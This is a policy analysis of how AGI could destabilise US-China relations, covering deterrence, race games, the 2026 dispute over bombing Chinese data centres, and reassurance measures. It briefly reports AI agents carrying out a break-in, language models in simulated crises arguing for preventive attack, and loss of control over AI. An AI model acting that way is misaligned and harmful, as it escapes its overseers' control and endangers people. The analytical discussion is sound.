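Fearon's critics mainly object that nobody can set limits on an intelligence far beyond our own. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon anticipates this objection, and replies that if we assume AI could do anything physics allows, including control people's minds, there is no defence against it and nobody could trust even their own government with it. The only sensible policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere at once. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence would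 struggle to do.

Neither side can prove its case, but Fearon's argument is more useful for the next several years. An attacker would need sensors, missiles and interceptors as well as good ideas, and factories take time to build them. The defender also has to build things, and if AI sped up the attacker's work tenfold, the defender's countermeasures might come too late. But hiding launchers, adding decoys and cutting network connections are mostly quicker than covering an ocean with sensors.

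A government can fear a first strike even if the strike would fail. Fearon thinks it unlikely that better odds of success from AI would lead leaders to launch one deliberately. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, as in Schelling's problem of the householder and the burglar.

### What a nuclear arsenal does not protect

The deterrence argument rules out conquest of a nuclear power more convincingly than it rules out other uses of an AI lead. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, the conflict becomes an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state will accept a very high risk to ensure its own survival but may not do so for a remote island or an ally's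 border, so a rival with better conventional forces could still get its way on such issues.

Taiwan is the most important case. Fearon thinks that if China obtained AI-assisted targeting first, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He expects AI to favour the defender over time, because an attacker has to cross open ground or water, where better sensors can find it and more accurate weapons can hit it. He also expects AI-assisted hacking to make commanders less sure that their own systems will work, which might discourage them from starting a complicated operation. But the benefits to the defender could come too late if one side got the technology well before the other.

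Fearon concludes that neither a sudden wonder weapon nor a change in the global balance of power is likely enough to justify an arms race or a preemptive attack. But he argued earlier that a declining state may go to war because of the terms it expects to face later. An AI lead that could not threaten Beijing's survival might still change the terms over Taiwan, which matter a great deal to both governments. However, nuclear weapons make preventive war extremely dangerous, and a government has less reason to take that risk when its survival is not at stake.

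Countries without nuclear weapons can also take little comfort from the argument. They would depend on an ally's willingness to risk nuclear war for them, and if they came to doubt it, some might want their own nuclear weapons.

### Is a fast race or a slow one more dangerous?

Two other contributors to the RAND volume disagree about when the danger would be greatest. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it would peak before AGI arrives, during a long period when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. They would assume the worst and might decide to strike before they fell further behind. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when poor information contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving quickly through the period before AGI could be safer than prolonging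 it.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She imagines governments using it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises would start from a misreading. Rivals could keep their own systems and agree only on common formats and testing methods. If the forecasts were roughly similar, diplomats would have a shared starting point.

The KGB's experience with computers is a reason for caution, because its analysts built an assumption about American intentions into their model and the falling score then seemed to confirm it. Kreps acknowledges that AI could amplify existing misperceptions if governments treated its output as objective, and that errors could build up over several steps of a decision. She recommends that armed forces test such systems early and agree on what to do when they go wrong.

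Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considers speed the danger. Companies in a hurry test their models less and protect them badly, and he expects governments to do the same once they use AI for national security. He describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on each side would respond to one another so quickly that people could not understand what was happening in time to stop it, and diplomatic hotlines might be too slow to help.

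He also thinks a state might start a preventive war to stop a rival from completing an AI that could neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent. The Cold War powers had years to develop the ideas and habits that kept them from fighting. With AI, the point of no return could be weeks or months away, or leaders could believe it is.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps allows 15 to 30 years for full AGI to arrive. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people can do on a computer, more cheaply and more effectively than people. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to his timetable than to hers.

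Kreps and Brundage also focus on different things, Kreps on how long the dangerous period lasts and Brundage on how dangerous each year of it is. If the risk of an attack is 1% a year for 15 years, the total risk is about 14%. If a faster race shortens the period to three years but raises the annual risk to 5%, the total is again about 14%. Kreps is right only if speed shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. Powell's model suggests that speed could raise the annual risk a great deal, because the same shift in power is harder to bargain over when it happens at once.

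Kreps's proposal depends on moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can follow one another's progress through published tests, estimates of computing power and similar signs. In the race of 2026, however, the best evidence about automated research is secret. The race has also been fast, so it combines the speed that worries Brundage with the ambiguity that worries Kreps.

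### Two games from RAND

Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each side can do and what it would get from each combination of choices. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple game in which two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a larger benefit, while the other receives a smaller one as the technology spreads. AGI carries more risk if the country that builds it has accelerated.

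Suppose, for example, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, while one that accelerates alone comes first nine times in ten. The expected harm from an AGI developed in haste falls on both countries, whichever built it. The table shows what each country would get if that harm were 20 or 30.

| Choices | Harm of 20 | Harm of 30 |
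|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 76 for it, 28 for the other | 67 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

With a harm of 20, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 70 they would get if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 30, a country that expects restraint from the other should also show restraint, because it then gets 70 rather than 67. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

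*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, the situation in the right-hand column. The two analyses therefore differ less about logic than about how dangerous hasty AI would be. Even in the right-hand column, a country would hold back only if it were more than 87.5% sure the other would too, because it would fare so badly if it held back alone.

This game leaves out what matters most for a preventive attack. Neither country can interfere with the other, and both have the same information and beliefs about the benefits and risks. The game therefore doesn't cover a government that fears a breakthrough its rival thinks is impossible.

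In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) allows the United States and China to interfere with each other. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where neither country can do better by changing its policy alone. Later versions of the game add repeated play, preemptive strikes, and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

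The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by giving them a reason not to cheat an opponent they will meet again. One possible explanation is that the loser could not punish the winner after a decisive breakthrough. Root's last extension is more hopeful. It adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, or AI that pursues the wrong goals. Cooperating against the spread of AGI can then become worthwhile.

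In the opening game, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium because each government is assumed to do better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. That large assumption may hold for quiet cyberattacks that cost little and are hard to trace. It is much less plausible for an attack that kills people or destroys a data centre, because the victim might respond with military force. The game shows how two governments that both preferred cooperation could end up sabotaging each other, but not how likely they are to see their choices in those terms. Burdette and Demelash's framework suggests that many leaders would not see them that way.

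### People and language models in simulated crises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, human players recommended how the American government should respond to a development in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they understood by "AGI". Those who thought it would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

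This supports the RAND framework's emphasis on belief, since people who faced the same scenario gave different advice. It also suggests a danger that the framework's four variables do not capture, which is that a government that bypassed normal procedures because it thought time was short would be more likely to act on a mistake. Those procedures are slow partly because they give sceptics a chance to object. In 1964 the slow work of officials like Robert Johnson gave President Johnson's advisers reasons not to attack China. Still, participants in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences of their advice, and recommending an aggressive response is very different from ordering an attack.

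In February 2026 the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne published a study of simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. In every game that involved a power transition, the models produced "act now" reasoning, which held, as Moltke had, that a state should move before the balance turned against it.

A language model's choices in a power-transition game are not a reliable forecast of what governments would do. Language models are trained on human writing, including many histories of 1914 and much of the theory of preventive war, so a model given a scenario about a closing window of opportunity can produce a fluent version of what strategists say in that situation. The scenario also specifies how power will shift, which is the question real governments find hardest. American officials, for example, spent years disagreeing about what a Chinese bomb would change.

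Someone arguing for an early attack is also weak evidence that the government will launch one. People argued for one in Berlin in 1912 and in Washington in 1951 and 1963, and each time the government did not attack. A model playing a leader has no cities to lose, no allies or voters to satisfy and no colleagues who might resign. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Payne himself argued that AI is poorly suited to tasks requiring empathy and an understanding of context. He thought an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

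The simulations would matter more if governments began asking such models for advice during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials could rely too heavily on the models, particularly when they have little time and more information than they can read. An official who was unsure whether to wait might then get a confidently worded argument for acting now from a model trained on the same books that the official's generals had read.

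## The dispute over striking Chinese data centres, September 2026

On 27 August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS recommended that the US government rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI. Eight days later Hu Xijin, a retired newspaper editor with a large following in China, called for missile attacks on the American mainland if the United States ever bombed Chinese data centres. Neither government had threatened the other. The idea spread through a report, an online talk and a chain of news stories, and sounded more alarming at almost every step.

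### The report and the talk

Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security programme, wrote the report "Superpowers and AGI". Headlines later called him a former Obama administration official, which is accurate but makes him sound closer to power than he was. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024), he was an adviser on the national security staff of Joe Biden, whose vice presidency ended in January 2017.

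The report covers far more than military force. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Stokes then works through four phases, from both countries still pursuing AGI to both having it. His nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, a technical system for tracking progress towards AGI, and an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China". The online summary does not explain what intervening would involve or mention strikes. CNAS (2026) promoted the report in a newsletter on 2 September as a study of how AGI would affect geopolitical competition.

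Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage from the full text on how a "laggard state" could attack the leading state's AGI. It could sabotage the systems by sending people in or by cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also bomb them, since "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes wrote that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez, quotes him calling it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

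American models were some months ahead, but Stokes thought China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics, and come close to AGI first. In that case, Stokes argued, Washington should consider strikes on the data centres that trained and ran the system, possibly before China had finished it, which would make them preventive attacks. Wilkins assumes the United States is the country behind, but the wording would fit either country, and in September 2026 China was behind. A Chinese planner could read the same passage as a list of actions to take against American data centres.

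Discussing the report at an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He thought policymakers should learn how AGI works before making policy about it, as they once had to with nuclear weapons. He said the best realistic outcome of the coming US-China talks on AI was for both sides to find them constructive. In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI, arguing that successful talks would lower the risk of a superpower war.

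The question about intelligence was sensible. In 1964, American analysts thought the material for China's first bomb would come from a reactor that did not exist. An AGI project could be even harder to find, because it can look like ordinary commercial computing. Suggesting an exercise was not radical, since Predd and colleagues had already simulated AGI crises at RAND, with someone playing the national security adviser.

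### How the headlines changed

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the talk on 4 September under the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The headline fairly summarised the most newsworthy part of the talk. The article mentioned the risk of a general war and quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. Hartung said that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking data centres over how China "might or might not" use them later would be "the height of recklessness". His second point would hold even if the danger of war were small, because a data centre, unlike a missile on a launch pad, has many uses, and the attacker would be guessing which one China intended.

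A Chinese version with a stronger headline, Guancha's *"Reckless in the Extreme": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centres* (2026), was online by 7:41 a.m. on 4 September in Beijing, still the evening of 3 September in Washington. The article kept Hartung's criticism and conceded that a think tank does not decide American policy. But it left out Stokes's warning about war and said he had compared the strikes to the way earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons, when he had been talking only about how policymakers learn. The military channel of the portal China.com carried the story the same day. On 5 September Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, repeated the nuclear comparison in a video.

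English and German coverage changed the proposal. Wilkins, writing for the American site Futurism, joined a sentence from the report to one that Stokes had spoken at the event, and presented both as written statements. By 11 September the headline of Collins's TechRadar article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), had dropped the word "consider". The same day, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "Crazy proposal", said the expert wanted the United States to bomb "China's AGI data centres", although China had no AGI. Neither headline mentioned that the strikes were supposed to follow a surprise breakthrough.

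Later accounts also made the criticism sound wider. The first stories named one American critic, Hartung. Hu then wrote of opposition from several people in American strategic circles, but he too named only Hartung. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes AI-generated summaries in its monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, called the recommendation "widely criticized as reckless", though the OECD says such entries are not its official view.

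Checking the source did not always help. One online commenter looked at CNAS's web page, found nothing about bombing and concluded that journalists had invented the quotations.

### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, six months before the dispute, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain while fighting the United States. The attacks showed that a country at war may treat commercial data centres as targets and can hit them with conventional weapons.

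Iran's attacks on data centres are a poor guide to what would follow a strike on China. Iran was already fighting, the buildings stood in countries without nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. An American attack on the Chinese mainland would start a war with a country that could destroy American cities.

Others had raised the idea before Stokes. "Superintelligence Strategy" had mentioned physical attacks on data centres eighteen months earlier, and in 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be ready to destroy a "rogue" data centre from the air. Those proposals applied to dangerous projects in general, whereas Stokes named China, and his remarks came three weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

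### Hu Xijin's reply

Hu used to edit the nationalist newspaper Global Times and remains one of China's best-known commentators. Late on 4 September he published *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026). He observed that officials in both countries avoid discussing such showdowns in public, and said he was writing as a retired journalist with an online following.

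Hu argued that the Chinese should not dismiss Stokes as one man with a wild idea, because American experts move in and out of government and Stokes might go back. Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. Hu also thought Washington had shown that it would use force or pressure for economic ends, citing Venezuela and the Panama Canal ports. In his view, an American strike would become possible if other pressure had failed and Washington believed that it could destroy the data centres and that China would not strike back.

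Hu focused on the last of these conditions, which China can change just by convincing Washington that it would retaliate. He wanted China to treat any strike as a declaration of war. He proposed that it respond by attacking American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific and, at the same time, targets in the United States. To hit the United States, he suggested intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, which he said cost no more than a few hundred million yuan each.

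This is ordinary deterrence, and Hu insisted that he wanted to prevent a war. But the weapon he chose, an intercontinental missile, would make a war much harder to limit. American satellites and radars can detect such a missile but cannot identify the kind of warhead it carries. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether China had begun a nuclear attack.

Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. The Pentagon has forecast that China will pass that number by 2030, and he hoped the forecast was right or too low. He had been saying this for years and repeated it in response to the CNAS report.

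His reply soon reached Taiwan, which would be in great danger in any war between the two countries. On 6 September i-Media, a Taiwanese outlet, published one of the more careful accounts. It listed CNAS's other recommendations and pointed out that Washington and Beijing were preparing to talk about AI safety while commentators discussed bombing. The broadcaster SET News ran a less careful headline about a "Chinese Communist wolf warrior" threatening to fire missiles at the American mainland. "Wolf warrior" usually refers to China's more aggressive diplomats, so viewers might well have thought the threat came from Beijing.

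### What officials said

China's Foreign Ministry is not known to have commented on the strikes. Guancha ended its article by restating China's standard position that people must keep control of military AI and that technology should not become a weapon between blocs, but this was not a new official response.

On 9 September the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, did tell the United States to stop making false accusations against China, but she was answering a different charge. The day before, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of building their models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who saw only a short clip of Mao could easily have thought she was talking about the data centres.

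In a second article on 9 September, Hu deliberately connected the CNAS report with the distillation charge and two speeches from the same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had announced that the agency would spy on China more widely and that private companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. Hu admitted that a think tank's report was not American policy, but he thought it revealed what the country's strategic elite wanted to do. He advised leading Chinese AI researchers not to travel to the United States for a while. None of the official statements he cited concerned military strikes, but they made Stokes's proposal look like part of a campaign.

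Ellis's speech has more in common with the report than Hu noticed. Stokes had also recommended preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China got it first, and said it had been decades since American intelligence was organised to collect technological secrets. There is no sign that the report influenced the CIA, and an agency would need far longer than twelve days to change course. Still, espionage was the only part of the proposal that resembled what the US government was doing, and it got much less attention than the proposed bombing.

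### What reached Beijing

No policy is known to have changed because of the dispute. No American official is known to have endorsed the strikes or ordered the exercise, and China announced no change to its nuclear forces.

The effect on threat perception is harder to judge. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute who appeared in the Kankan News video, took the talk of strikes as a sign of American desperation, and Hu said much the same in his second article. On this view, Washington was making threats because China was catching up, which makes the United States look more hostile but less likely to gain a decisive advantage. China would then have little reason to attack first, but it would have a reason to build more missiles, and American planners would have to work out why it was building them.

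An official in Beijing should have learned very little from the report, because American think tanks publish aggressive ideas whether or not their government is interested. Suppose the official thought there was a 2% chance that Washington was seriously preparing such strikes. If a report like this had an 80% chance of appearing in that case and a 60% chance otherwise, reading it should raise the estimate to less than 3%. But suppose the official mistook it for a government document, with the same 80% chance of appearing if Washington was preparing strikes but only a 5% chance otherwise. The estimate would rise to about 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on who the official thinks published the report. An American official who mistook Hu for a spokesman would make the same error.

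Beijing also has some reason to take unofficial talk seriously. When the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in 1963 that President Kennedy was determined to stop the Chinese bomb, US officials were studying how to do it, and most of what they wrote stayed secret for decades.

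## Proposals to reassure rivals about American AI

In September 2026 the idea of bombing Chinese data centres reached Beijing within hours. An American promise never to use AI to destroy another state would get there just as fast, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, because the United States could easily make that promise without intending to keep it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make it believable without giving up its lead.

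They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten a rival's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. The feared action is "trampling". A restrained United States could still build the AI and grow rich from it. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from another Washington think tank, uses the same word for something else, a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy.)

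Patell and Guest describe two kinds of measures. Costly signals use some kind of cost to show a government's intentions or change its incentives. Foreclosure guarantees make trampling very difficult or impossible.

### Promises with a price

Costly signals differ in when a state pays and whether keeping its word saves it money. The AI examples in the table come from Patell and Guest or are closely based on their discussion.

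| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty, which would cost it its reputation if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI follow such a rule |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Permanent staff who maintain and audit the rule |
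| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips placed under another country's control |

Sunk costs work well for signalling threats but badly for signalling restraint. A government that mobilises its army shows that it is serious, because a bluffing government would rather save the money. But suppose a preventive war would cost the leading state 40, and dominating its rival would be worth 60 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 40 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 100, because peace now also gives it the chance to dominate later. It will match anything the restrained government is willing to spend, so the rival can't tell from the spending which kind of government it faces. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

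Tying hands can work, because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. In the example, a penalty above 60 would make even an aggressive government better off keeping its word. The rival could then rely on the promise even though it still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could increase the political penalty by insisting on being consulted before any first strike, though the requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a strike by AI-run weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end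 within hours.

The United States could reassure a rival through reducible costs, which don't depend on anyone's disapproval. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked the rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But chips abroad are also exposed to attack by others. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

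A more extreme version would replace the host with an automatic switch that could cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was similar in that UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. But a false alarm could cripple American defences during a crisis, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to trigger a false alarm. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think Washington would be very unlikely to accept them today.

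### A stronger state and a different government

Any promise about advanced AI has to bind a state that may become far more powerful than it was when it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, which is a form of the commitment problem. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a penalty worth 3% of national income when the promise was made would then be worth 0.3%. Other governments might also lose their means of punishing the United States. Mueller similarly argues, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that a state's vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour.

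The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Presidents leave office, and people who sincerely oppose domination may change their minds once they are able to dominate. Patell and Guest show how this could undermine an otherwise credible signal. Let c be the harm a preventive war would do to the rival, V the harm the rival would suffer if it were dominated, and p the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage. If an attack would certainly remove the danger, the rival stays at peace only while p is no greater than c/V.

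Suppose that attacking covertly would leave the rival 20 units worse off, and having the advantage used against it would leave it 100 units worse off. The rival can then tolerate a 20% chance that a president who would use the advantage takes office. If each American election carried a 15% chance of producing such a president, the rival could accept one election before the advantage arrived. Over two elections the chance would be about 28%, and the rival would attack, even though it trusted the president who had made the promise.

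Intentions can change, and regular diplomacy helps a little with this problem because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence of them. Appointing officials with long records of caution about using force also helps a little. However, Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences will nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions. He expects these audiences to believe a government's actions when they conflict with its words.

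Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence at all, which is one reason they favour deterrence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores how states could deliberately build trust. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Patell and Guest accept that no single measure is likely to be enough and propose combining several.

### Putting the threat out of reach

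A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems if it worked, because a stronger or more aggressive government still couldn't do what the guarantee had made impossible. One version would keep dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, out of American AI systems. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them against other states, whoever gave the order.

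Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave. They could easily add respect for other states' sovereignty, and Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if officials could bypass it. Guaranteeing it would be far harder, because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train the refusals away. A guarantee would also seem to conflict with the June 2026 directive against AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

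Even a model that always refused to design weapons might contribute to ordinary research that others turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the restriction. To prevent that, each generation of AI would have to refuse to work on any new model that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest point out that this would conflict with AI safety, because developers want to be able to correct a model's goals, and that the same technique could make bad rules permanent.

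Restrictions on weapons may be more practical. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But a machine would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and both sides would try to fool it. A simpler restriction would disable a weapon outside a permitted area, so the machine would only have to determine its location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that shuts down on entering an adversary's airspace. That missile could not retaliate either, so the restriction would suit new AI-designed weapons better than the existing nuclear deterrent. It would also reassure a rival only if restricted weapons made up much of the American arsenal.

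### How much reassurance is enough

All these measures look weak against a rival that is certain the United States will dominate it, but governments are rarely certain. A rival will see less danger if it doubts any of the three beliefs Patell and Guest describe: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would abuse it.

Suppose a rival will attack if it puts the danger above 20%. If it is certain of the first two beliefs and 90% sure of American hostility, the United States has to reduce that 90% to 20%, which may be impossible. If the rival is instead 50% sure of the first belief and 60% sure of the second, it puts the danger at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, and the United States only has to reduce its certainty of American hostility to about 66%. IAPS reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical about large language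 models than their American counterparts, which suggests that some of them already give the first two beliefs low probabilities.

Reassurance can also be temporary, since a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs a promise to hold only until then. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could leave assets in escrow for a fixed period after its AI passed some threshold, which would give others time to negotiate or improve their own systems.

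Some signals could make matters worse by changing the other two beliefs. Patell and Guest discuss tighter oversight of Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons, and warn that rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were coming. Suppose new rules cut the rival's belief in American hostility from 90% to 70% but raised its belief that a decisive advantage was possible from 50% to 65%. The danger would be 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 27%, the same as before. The United States would do better to start with measures that reveal nothing about its laboratories' progress, such as a general law on war powers.

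### If the advantage comes slowly

Mazarr thinks a sudden decisive advantage is unlikely, so his proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, depends less on making the United States trustworthy. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through "a thousand incremental steps", so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. Greater intelligence may bring only modest gains in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, where many causes interact and chance plays a large part. Mazarr also expects developers to need methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly argues that Washington misreads the competition as one decisive race, like the races for the atomic bomb and for space.

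The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr gives the last part the most weight because he thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or AI systems that cause harm on their own. In February 2026 he thought the first might come within several months, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents followed in July.

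AI progress in 2026 was uneven. Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, while other AI agents failed at original research. But unevenness is reassuring only if the fields that advance first are fairly harmless, and hacking is not. A rival with missile submarines would be very concerned if submarine detection were among the first fields to advance, even if all the others advanced slowly.

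Small advances can also come quickly. A hundred in one year could shift as much power as a single leap, and by Powell's reasoning they would be about as hard to bargain over. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such forecasts are weak evidence, but they make it risky to rely on progress being slow.

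Mazarr admits that leaders who expected a sudden, decisive change might still act dangerously. By Patell and Guest's standards, the promise not to attack that he proposes is not credible unless some sacrifice backs it, and he agrees that promises alone would not be enough. His call for continued investment could also undermine the reassurance, because heavy American spending to avoid falling behind looks to officials in Beijing much like an attempt to win the race.

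### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less trust than either of the other proposals. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. They don't offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

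This changes a different part of the rival's calculation. The rival that saw a 27% chance of losing 100 units was willing to accept a loss of 20 to carry out a covert operation that was sure to succeed. If spare data centres and better security cut the chance of success to 70%, the operation would prevent only about 19 units of expected harm, which is less than the 20 it would lose by acting. But the rival would still be just as frightened, and might respond in another way, by building more missiles or speeding up its own AI.

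Resilience would do more to calm China if China had it too, because a Chinese government confident that it could withstand new American weapons would have less to fear from an American lead. Mazarr comes close to this point when he says that nuclear peace rested on each side's secure ability to retaliate. Washington would find this conclusion awkward because it rarely welcomes improvements in Chinese defences.

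*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, objects that China could misread hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. It also questions whether the strategy would be "relatively low-cost", since spare capacity and tighter security take money and engineers away from AI progress. These are fair concerns, but a resilient data centre threatens nobody directly, and Mueller notes that most such protection adds little offensive power. Jackson (2026) makes a commercial case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that even a modest advantage in it could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

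In his earlier chapter, Mueller observed that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Restraint and Rideout mostly avoid this conflict, because the United States could protect its laboratories while limiting how it used their products. Chips in escrow are an exception, because they reassure a rival only if the host country can destroy them.

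### Concessions, inspections and companies

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from reassuring its adversaries, because a war with China would do America terrible harm even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Americans would also want reassurance if they were behind. When Predd and colleagues had players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise consider what might happen if China reached AGI first, the players wanted their government to be able to judge quickly whether such a lead would last.

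This answer is convincing as long as the United States is promising only not to threaten a rival's survival. But a declining state may also fear the terms that a stronger rival will impose, and a promise not to destroy the Chinese state would leave Washington free to use its new leverage to press China on Taiwan or trade. Extending the promise to those subjects would be a real concession. Patell and Guest see a related danger, that rivals could use the new ways of making binding promises to extract ones the United States ought to refuse. The United States might also want to use force on an ally's behalf, as it partly did in its 2025 strikes on Iran, and a rival would worry that Washington could justify trampling it in the same way.

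Verification is the more serious difficulty. To believe a guarantee about American AI, China would have to know that the systems it could see were safe and that no others were hidden. Checking the visible systems would require inspectors to examine models without learning how to copy them, and to check that nobody had altered the models afterwards. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking most of the large computing facilities in the United States. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same volume as Mueller, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look alike, which makes cheating easy, and inspections close enough to catch cheating would expose military and industrial secrets.

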